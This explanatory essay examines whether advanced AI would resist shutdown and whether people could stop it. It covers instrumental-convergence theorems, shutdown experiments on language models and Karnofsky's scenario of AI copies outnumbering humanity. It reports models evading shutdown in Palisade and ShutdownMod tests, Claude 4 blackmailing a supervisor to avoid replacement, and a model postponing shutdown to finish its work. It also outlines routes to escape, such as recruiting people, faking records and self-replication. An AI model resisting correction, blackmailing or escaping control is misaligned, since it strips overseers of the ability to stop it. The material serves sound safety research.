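Others explain the danger without mentioning species or heirs. In a November 2026 interview, quoted at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a rapid series of improvements during which developers would at some point become unable to control the systems they were producing. He also feared that they would find it hard to slow down, partly because someone might steal any powerful system that a company held back for safety reasons. A person who hoped for a worthy successor could share all of these worries.

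### Critch's two probabilities

In 2024 Critch estimated how the risk of extinction divides between a sudden loss of control and a more gradual process. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI and split the other 85% into two parts:

- He put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems, and goes extinct as a result, at about 35%. Most of this (28 percentage points) was for events before 2030 that would seal humanity's fate, with everyone dead before 2040.
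- He gave an additional 50% to humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI after its development, and dying out as a result. Most of this (40 percentage points) fell between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

The second figure is a share of all possible futures. By Critch's estimates, humanity avoids the first kind of extinction in 65% of all futures, but dies out from the second kind in 50% of all futures. If humanity avoided the first kind, it would therefore still have about a 77% chance of dying out from the second. These estimates are Critch's personal judgements, and he offered no model that produces them.

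Critch calls the gradual process industrial dehumanization, in which companies automate one industry after another until machines can sustain an economy without people. The industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, grow while those that serve only people, such as health care, farming and education, decline. He expects the deaths to come from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three.

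He thought this would happen because some people would accept it. He used "successionism" to mean expecting machines to cause human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepting that outcome. He expected 1% to 10% of humans to tolerate the process and gain power through it until they died too. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he believed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These conversations weren't a survey, and people may tell a colleague things they would never act on.

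Critch traced successionism to several attitudes. Some people regard AI systems as humanity's children, fall in love with them, or would sacrifice humanity for a future beyond it. Others hate humanity, put themselves or their own group first, or can't see past a short-term goal. The last few attitudes don't fit the term well. An executive who ignores long-term damage because profits are good this year hasn't foreseen and accepted extinction, and may have no opinion about successors. If people like that do most of the damage, arguing against successionism won't do much to stop it, because the cause is selfishness and short-sightedness.

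Critch stressed that obedient AI would not solve this problem, because it might obey people who didn't care whether humanity survived. He proposed building up the industries that serve humans, so that powerful businesses would have a stake in keeping people alive. He particularly favored health care, where he had co-founded a company.

The two routes can overlap, since machines that had escaped control might also build an economy without people. When a reader asked whether the two routes assumed different AI capabilities, Critch explained that he counted any overlap under the 35%. He did so partly because he could add the two probabilities only if no future was counted under both. He also regarded the loss of control as the main cause, because after it people could not prevent their extinction, whatever its direct cause. The additional 50% covers only futures without such a loss of control,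 and in his replies he attributed extinction in those futures to industrial dehumanization caused by successionism.

The same reader doubted that the second route would have time to kill everyone. Most stories in which AI kills everyone within a decade assume very advanced technology, with attack much easier than defence. If people had such technology and kept control of it, the reader argued, somebody would probably kill everyone with it, deliberately or by accident, long before a slow change in the economy could.

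Critch agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely explanation. But his forecast ran to 2050, which left time for the slower process. This only partly answers the objection, because weapons would presumably be even more destructive by the 2040s. It also isn't clear how he would classify a case where someone used an obedient AI to kill everyone next year, since that would involve neither losing control of the AI nor gradually surrendering the economy.

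Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. On this view, the hard part is getting them to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it. Critch's account holds only if the tolerant minority gains power before the majority notices what is happening. That could happen if automating quickly made companies much richer than their rivals, but Critch mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it.

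### Handing over control willingly

Some people want humanity to survive but would still choose to give AIs control. Alexander distinguishes "true successionism", in which AIs take over and kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which people put trustworthy AIs in charge because this serves human interests. He opposes the first and finds the second plausible.

One of Alexander's reasons is that human control may itself become dangerous. A would-be tyrant today needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce orders, and they can refuse. Once machines do both jobs, a handful of officials could seize power and keep it. He therefore suggests machine soldiers loyal to democracy instead of to any person. He accepts that this is a kind of handover, and a more final one than relying on human soldiers. Citizens could still vote, but the result would count only as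 long as the machines kept obeying it.

Teslo reads Alexander as favouring his most far-reaching proposal, in which people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it shares their interests, and tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts that anyone could ever be sure enough of such an AI, and she asks where most of humanity consents to this.

The subject became a public quarrel in November 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some Anthropic employees agreed that humans would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both defended human authority, and that Anthropic disputed the portrayal. In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive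 replied that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea", and distinguished it from letting AI drive a car or design a drug.

Opponents of a handover still need an alternative. The AI researcher Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor other AIs and keep ahead of them. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, he expects this plan to fail on the present course and knows of no good way to enforce the speed limit on progress that it would require. The essay concludes that every alternative to a handover is worse except not building superintelligent AI.

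The claim that control matters more than succession still holds if a handover is permanent. People who switch on a system that nobody can stop have lost control of it, even if they all voted for it. Their agreement doesn't make the system's goals safer, and if they have misjudged it, they can't reverse the decision. Alexander's AI representatives are different as long as the override works, because people can still take back control.

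The claim is harder to defend for Critch's second route. For much of that process, humanity could stop the machines if everyone agreed to. The people directing the machines still control them and don't mind where the process is heading. It might later become impossible to stop, but if the machines stayed obedient to the end, humanity could die out without the machines ever escaping human control. A working off switch protects humanity only if someone who wants humanity to survive can use it. People's views on succession matter a great deal in these futures because they affect whether people would use the switch.

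Consent is a separate problem. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody has voted on whether companies should build machines that replace people, and that the companies ask the public only how to adjust those machines. A vote would answer that objection for the people who took part, but a permanent handover of control would also bind everyone born later.

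## Whether a capable system would resist being stopped

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would already have anticipated being switched off and taken steps to prevent it. It wouldn't need any wish to stay alive, because being switched off would stop it from achieving the objective people gave it. Russell reports that perhaps the most common response from AI researchers to warnings about such machines is "we can always just switch it off". He thinks people could no more do that than they could beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

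Russell claims that the machine would try to prevent a shutdown and that it would succeed. These are separate claims, because a weak machine could try and fail, and a very powerful one could make no attempt. Whether the machine would try depends on its goals, while its success depends on its abilities and on what people can do about them.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, saw no reason for a machine to resist being stopped, because AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly thought that stories of machines overthrowing humans project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell's answer to both is that a machine wouldn't need such an instinct, because avoiding shutdown would help it achieve nearly any objective people gave it.

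### Instrumental convergence

Resisting being stopped is the best-known case of instrumental convergence. Russell's short version of the argument is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued for the idea in 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues summarise his point in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016): even a robot otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would keep it from its goal.

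Bostrom gave the claim its standard wording in 2012. He wrote that achieving certain aims would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and inferred that these aims "are likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is right, a machine won't necessarily drop a harmful goal as it becomes more intelligent. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell accepts that it might understand them perfectly well, but argues that it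 wouldn't treat them as problems unless its goals gave it a reason to.

The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's wording conflates the claim that staying on would help a system reach its goal with the claim that the system will try to stay on. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Stealing would help most people with most of their plans, but most don't steal, because they also care about things that stealing would violate.

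Thorstad applies this to AI in a later paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A system may have many goals, and respect for human preferences could be among them. To predict that it will resist being stopped, one needs to know all its goals and how it weighs them. He adds that an argument about extinction works only if systems resist in the particular situations where carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many goals, so a system that foresaw one might have a good reason to stop.

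Thorstad is right that the general claim doesn't establish this much. But his point about catastrophe is less reassuring than it looks, because it holds only if the system foresees the catastrophe and has goals that the catastrophe would damage. A system that runs one mine among thousands might have no reason to think its own work was dangerous, and a system whose only goal was to make paper clips would lose nothing if humans died out.

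Other philosophers question different parts of the argument. Sharadin (2025) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a machine might have no reason to stop people from giving it new goals. It could still have a reason to stop them from turning it off, since that would end its pursuit of its current goal.

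### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith, Critch and two colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, which an agent moves between by taking actions. A reward function gives each state a score. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy scores higher. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions, without assuming a particular one.

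A system can favor staying on without valuing survival in itself, because shutdown is only one outcome, while staying on gives access to several. Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a hallway with three rooms and stay in any of them forever. The scores for shutdown and for the three rooms are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest score, so a robot that seeks the highest score avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would do so 99 times in 100.

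Turner and colleagues reach this kind of result without assuming that the scores are random. Any four different scores, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six give the 9 to shutdown, and 18 give it to a room. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they are counting rearrangements in this way. Whatever the initial assignment of scores, at least as many of its rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

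Their main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, meaning states or cycles of states in which an agent can remain indefinitely. It has the following conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy and cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping some states with others turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
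- The two sets together share no states with the other long-run outcomes that could be best for some reward function.

Under these conditions, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one, for most reward functions. It follows that an agent will tend not to end up in any one state if it has others it could stay in. It might still pass through an ordinary state on its way to another, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even if they are nothing like the game's real scoring.

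The argument depends heavily on the agent being far-sighted. If the robot at the fork cared only about its next step, it would compare the score for shutdown with the score for the hallway, and either would be equally likely to be higher.

Turner and colleagues concluded that far-sighted optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They cautioned that systems that learn complicated tasks are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, and that engineers try to choose good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. They also didn't formally understand when an agent seeking power would take power away from anyone else.

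The last of these seems the most serious. The theorem counts possible goals, but the danger depends on which goals training produces. The count also depends on treating shutdown as a single outcome. A robot that cared about what happened after someone turned it off would face many shutdown outcomes, and the result could change.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used ordinary decision theory to ask what a rational AI would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He found that it would be somewhat biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and giving itself more options later. He thinks these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

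The biases can also conflict. In comments on a draft, Gallow explained that an action that opens up many later choices is favored because more plans begin with it, but disfavored because those plans are less predictable. He had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a given decision. Survival is attractive in Turner's theorem because it keeps options open, so this uncertainty weakens predictions about real machines based on the theorem.

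Gallow suggested that critics should question how he assigned probabilities to Sia's desires. He assumed that how much she values one possible world is independent of how much she values any other. This is unrealistic, because an agent that likes paper clips will value two worlds full of paper clips about equally. A more realistic assumption could make the biases stronger or weaker, depending on which goals are likely.

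In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring the theory closer to systems that people actually train. In Thorstad's account of their result, training fixes how an agent behaves in situations it has met, but many reward functions would fit that behaviour, and the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. The agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's score with the score of a state the agent could keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough, the new function favours carrying on, so the agent is as likely to resist as to comply. The more states it could keep returning to, the more such swaps there are, and the chance that it accepts shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

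Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He argues that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about an unattended albino snake, and he thinks modern AI systems generalise in much the same way. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't settle which lesson a system will generalise. If its training mainly rewarded finishing tasks, it might apply "finish the task" to a new situation instead of "stop when asked". Thorstad accepts that it is reasonable to worry about training that includes few shutdown requests, but he denies that the theorem supports this worry.

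### The off-switch game

The power-seeking theorem assumes that the machine has a fixed goal and knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, asked what would change if the machine was trying to serve a human but wasn't sure what the human wanted. In their off-switch game, the machine is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to either allow the action or switch the machine off.

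Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Only the human knows which value is correct.

| The machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine of this kind never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision gives the machine useful information, because a rational human allows a good action and blocks a bad one.

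The machine loses this reason to defer if it becomes certain of the action's value and the human sometimes makes mistakes. If it is certain that the action is worth +10 to the human, acting at once and deferring to a perfect human both give +10. But if the human would wrongly switch it off one time in ten, deferring gives only +9, so a machine designed to maximize the human's benefit will bypass the switch.

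Between these extremes, the more confident the machine is that the action is good, the less human error it should tolerate. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice equally often whether the action is good or bad. With the original 0.6 probability that the action is good, deferring is best as long as the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time. That limit falls to about 18% at a probability of 0.9 and about 2% at 0.99.

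Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the case where the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The machine's incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here μ is the machine's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is, on average, to allow the action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The machine does better by deferring when Δ is positive, so it should defer more readily if it is unsure and the human's decisions reflect what is actually good for her.

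A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The same reasoning becomes dangerous if a very capable machine treats adults the way the car treats the toddler. It might be wrong about what people want, yet confident that they are the ones who are mistaken.

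Making the machine extremely unsure of what the human wants doesn't solve this alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies does less good for the human, and that this loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the machine can learn about the human's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't. In these cases, giving them more information can either increase or reduce the machine's deference.

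The most demanding assumption is that the machine's goal is to benefit the human. If it has some other goal, the human's decision to press the switch isn't evidence about anything relevant to that goal, and Russell's original argument applies again. The game therefore shows how a machine could have a reason to accept shutdown, but engineers would still have to build one with the goal of benefiting the human.

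### The shutdown theorem and a possible remedy

Another approach is to design an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its goal is, which researchers call the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements. The agent should turn off safely when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, neither block nor force that activation, and otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. The ban on forcing a shutdown matters because an agent that tried to get itself shut down would be useless.

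The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that these requirements conflict with some ordinary-looking assumptions about rational choice. He considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make that more likely. As Thorstad sets out the theorem, the agent must meet six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
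- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if someone shifts probability between two prospects that it considers equally good.
- It plans ahead by predicting what it would choose later.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows.

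Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left alone, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to follow from that.

Suppose an agent expects 10 units of whatever it values if it stays on and 4 if someone presses its off button. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent expects 7 units. If it cuts that chance to 10%, it expects 9.4. The agent leaves the button alone only if it values both outcomes equally.

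One way to get this would be to make the agent value being on and being off exactly equally, but if staying on later comes to offer even slightly more value, the agent has a reason to resist being stopped. Thornley instead proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. Given two futures in which it runs for an hour, it prefers the one where it achieves more. It has no preference between an hour-long future and a day-long one, however much it could achieve in the day, so it has no reason to give anything up for more time.

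In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on small grids without favoring longer or shorter games. The agents could make a game last longer by stepping on a button. The training rewarded them for choosing between game lengths at random and for collecting as many coins as possible in a game of a given length. They came close to the best possible results on both measures.

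Thorstad objects that the remedy reduces performance too much. In his example, a game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more and lets the agent reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button. One that follows Thornley's rule presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a million coins. Cullen and colleagues were aware of this problem. Some loss of performance is unavoidable, since an agent willing to do a lot to gain extra time will also have a reason to resist shutdown. But the loss could discourage companies from using the remedy, particularly if their competitors don't.

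Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify such a remedy. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to obey once he tells it to drop it. Thornley's theorem covers what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A request could change those preferences, either because the agent takes it as a sign that carrying on would be disastrous or because it cares about doing what people ask.

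The first of these is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it likewise assumes that the agent cares about the harm and trusts the person warning it. The second would break Thornley's sixth condition, because the agent would mind interfering with the button after a request. Thornley had argued that training an agent to mind this would be hard. Thorstad replies that special training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. They disagree largely about how much ordinary training already teaches a system to care about what people want.

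### Shutdown experiments on language models

Since 2025, researchers have looked for shutdown resistance in large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In the best-known experiment, three researchers at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems.

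According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers clarified that the model should accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

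Thorstad thinks we can learn little about catastrophes from these results. The models couldn't do any serious harm, the experiment used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model. The first two points are fair, but the third is less comforting because a single resistant system could cause a disaster if it was as capable as the rest.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They examined the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's experiment and found that it was aimed at finishing what the model treated as its main task. The reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. The researchers compared the model's position to that of an escape-room player who spots the key to the next door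 and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume that they were supposed to find a way around this.

The model stopped resisting when Rajamanoharan and Nanda clearly told it that accepting shutdown came first. So did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. All the models also complied when told to shut down after finishing the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment gave no good evidence of a survival drive, though they didn't rule one out. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication exercise, left open whether models given the clearer instructions would resist again under greater pressure.

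In the comments on the DeepMind post, a critic replied that instrumental convergence never required a survival drive. The critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish some maths problems is following exactly the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described. In the critic's view, clear instructions worked because current models put following instructions ahead of finishing the task, but people can't list every harmful shortcut in advance.

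A defender of the DeepMind reading distinguished between goals that a model gets from its instructions and goals that it carries from task to task. If models have only the first kind, people could give them a rule that overrides every task, such as never doing anything their makers would disapprove of if fully informed. The critic thought the distinction mattered less, because a model that started each task with a new goal could still work out each time that shutdown would get in the way. Both agreed that clear instructions had removed the resistance in this experiment, but they disagreed about whether the same method would keep working in more capable systems with longer tasks.

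Another experiment is harder to explain by a conflict with the task. Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a follow-up quoted in a comment on the DeepMind post, most of the models Anthropic tested still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails stated that their replacement shared their goals.

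Some of these models reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company. Others doubted what the emails claimed about the replacement, and some simply made statements like "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic's researchers thought the behavior probably came from a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups this kind of blackmail with reports of models protecting other models from shutdown.

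*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) reported the most direct later test of the ambiguity explanation. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut them off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how a model responded. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six different requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. They told the models who the trusted operator was, listed stopping as an available action, and let them check a digital signature to find out whether a request was genuine.

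Under these conditions, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of standard programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version on the two sets of standard tasks without the signature check or the accompanying instructions. In a third test, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the models read while working. There the correct response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the 3.6% rate, were:

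| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

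These results support much of the DeepMind explanation. A message telling a programming agent to stop could come from its operator or from an attacker, and a model that ignores suspicious messages will sometimes ignore a real one. Fable 5 often carried on when it couldn't check a request, but it almost never stopped for a fake one, and on these tasks it always stopped when it could confirm that the request was real. The signature may not explain all of the improvement, because the version with the check also gave the models clearer instructions about stopping.

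Ambiguity doesn't explain all the failures, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, but less than 1% of all the tests there. Some may have resulted from confusion about the available actions, because in nearly a fifth of the failures in those sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

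In another 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the tasks, the model's stated reason was that its work came first. Kimi K3 confirmed one shutdown request, then postponed shutting down because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. When another request told it to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A model's stated reason isn't always what produced its behaviour, but these replies resemble the narrow kind of instrumental convergence that the critics of the DeepMind reading had in mind.

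Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The standard tasks averaged about 0.95 or higher. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of genuine use, and models failed to stop in only 1.4% of the developer sessions. That low rate is mildly reassuring, although the tested models might have noticed signs of a test that the other two missed.

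Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models stop when asked. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. All the goals came from the assigned task, so the tests do not show how a system would respond if it had acquired a lasting goal of its own during training.

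## Whether people could still stop a system that resisted

Operators can stop nearly every AI system in use today by revoking its permissions, disconnecting it or switching off the machine it runs on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that this works well when a model runs on known hardware. They argue that these measures may not be enough if the dangerous activity involves several systems in different organisations, or if people and other programs have already acted on a system's output. Switching off the original system may then prevent some further damage but doesn't undo what has already happened.

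To avoid being stopped, a system would have to get past the ordinary off switch and then withstand whatever emergency measures people took.

### Three abilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger suggest that technological autonomy, fast replication and social acumen might each make a system prepotent. A system strong enough in one of these could be poor at much else, so it wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

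A technologically autonomous system could do original science and engineering better than all the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals together. Critch and Krueger see two ways this might lead to prepotence. The system could build another system that was prepotent, if whatever sets its priorities directed it to. Or it could expand its own scientific work in the physical world until people couldn't compete with it, just as other animals can't compete with human industry. This ability comes close to superintelligence, since the system would have to outdo humanity's combined experts across a very wide range of work. It excludes only things like general wisdom and social skill.

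The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, has published some of the most detailed measurements of what they can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. Models also beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions and gave better advice than human experts on failed laboratory experiments. But they still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, partly because they failed to join the sequences in the right order.

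AISI compared models with individual experts, and people did the physical work in the laboratory tests. A technologically autonomous system would have to outperform all experts combined and work without their help. Models released since then are considerably more capable, but none is known to have carried out a large programme of physical research and engineering without people.

Fast replication means that a system copies itself and uses up the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that kills a large animal as a side effect of taking its cells apart for material to make more viruses. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense, but it only has to solve the narrow problem of overwhelming or getting around the immune system. A self-copying machine would likewise only have to defeat the people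 and programs that try to find and remove it.

The comparison with a virus is less exact for software than for physical machines. A virus can reproduce in many cells, whereas most phones and laptops aren't powerful enough to run a leading AI model. A program that spread to thousands of data centres would be hard to remove, but to consume the planet it would also need machines that could mine ore, generate power and build more machines.

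Existing tests of replication cover only software. AISI's *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) out of its developer's computers, getting the copy running elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time. The five models in the original study could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up copies that would last. *RepliBench* concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

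AISI reports that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, it found that the five best models were still much better at getting money and computing power than at moving onto new computers and keeping access to them. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

AISI tested separate parts of the process in sealed environments, using simulated versions of services such as payment processors where possible, so these figures don't mean that a model could escape and survive 60% of the time. AISI argues that a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do every part would succeed. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can, and they offer less reassurance as scores rise. The published results predate the models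 of 2026.

The third ability, social acumen, would let a system manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to Hitler's highly influential use of language during political unrest. Words can contribute to killing on that scale, but Hitler also commanded a party, a police force and an army, and other countries eventually defeated him. To be unstoppable, a system would have to win over most of the world's powerful countries or keep them from uniting against it.

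AISI's trends report describes models as increasingly persuasive. AISI also found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, so a manipulative system would have an audience. But persuading a government to give up control of its power stations is much harder than changing someone's mind about a political issue.

A system with modest skill in several areas might not need extreme skill in any one of them. For example, a program that can't pass an identity check could persuade or pay a person to pass it.

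### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he asks who would win if AI systems with human-like skills coordinated against humanity, leaving aside why they would want to.

He imagines a single AI system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ calculations to train it and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run it. The computing that trained the system could therefore run it for

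10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number might quickly reach billions.

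The two inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for a system that arrives around 2036. The result depends heavily on both. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and changing only that figure to the central estimate would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He notes that using the central estimates throughout would make the number larger, but would also put the system further in the future. Even 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would be a formidable opponent, though identical copies would probably share weaknesses, so a method that caught one might catch many.

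Karnofsky thinks people's ability to unplug the servers would make things harder for the AI copies but shouldn't be much comfort. The copies might use promises, threats or deception to recruit people who would buy property and rent servers in their own names. They might also fake a company's records so that its machines appeared to be doing useful work. Either way, they would gain a base that the authorities had no obvious reason to raid. They could use it to make money, build weapons and break into other computers until the base was too dangerous to attack.

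Keeping AI systems rare might not prevent this. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world with plenty of spare computing power as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped copy could rent some of that power and use it to run more copies of itself.

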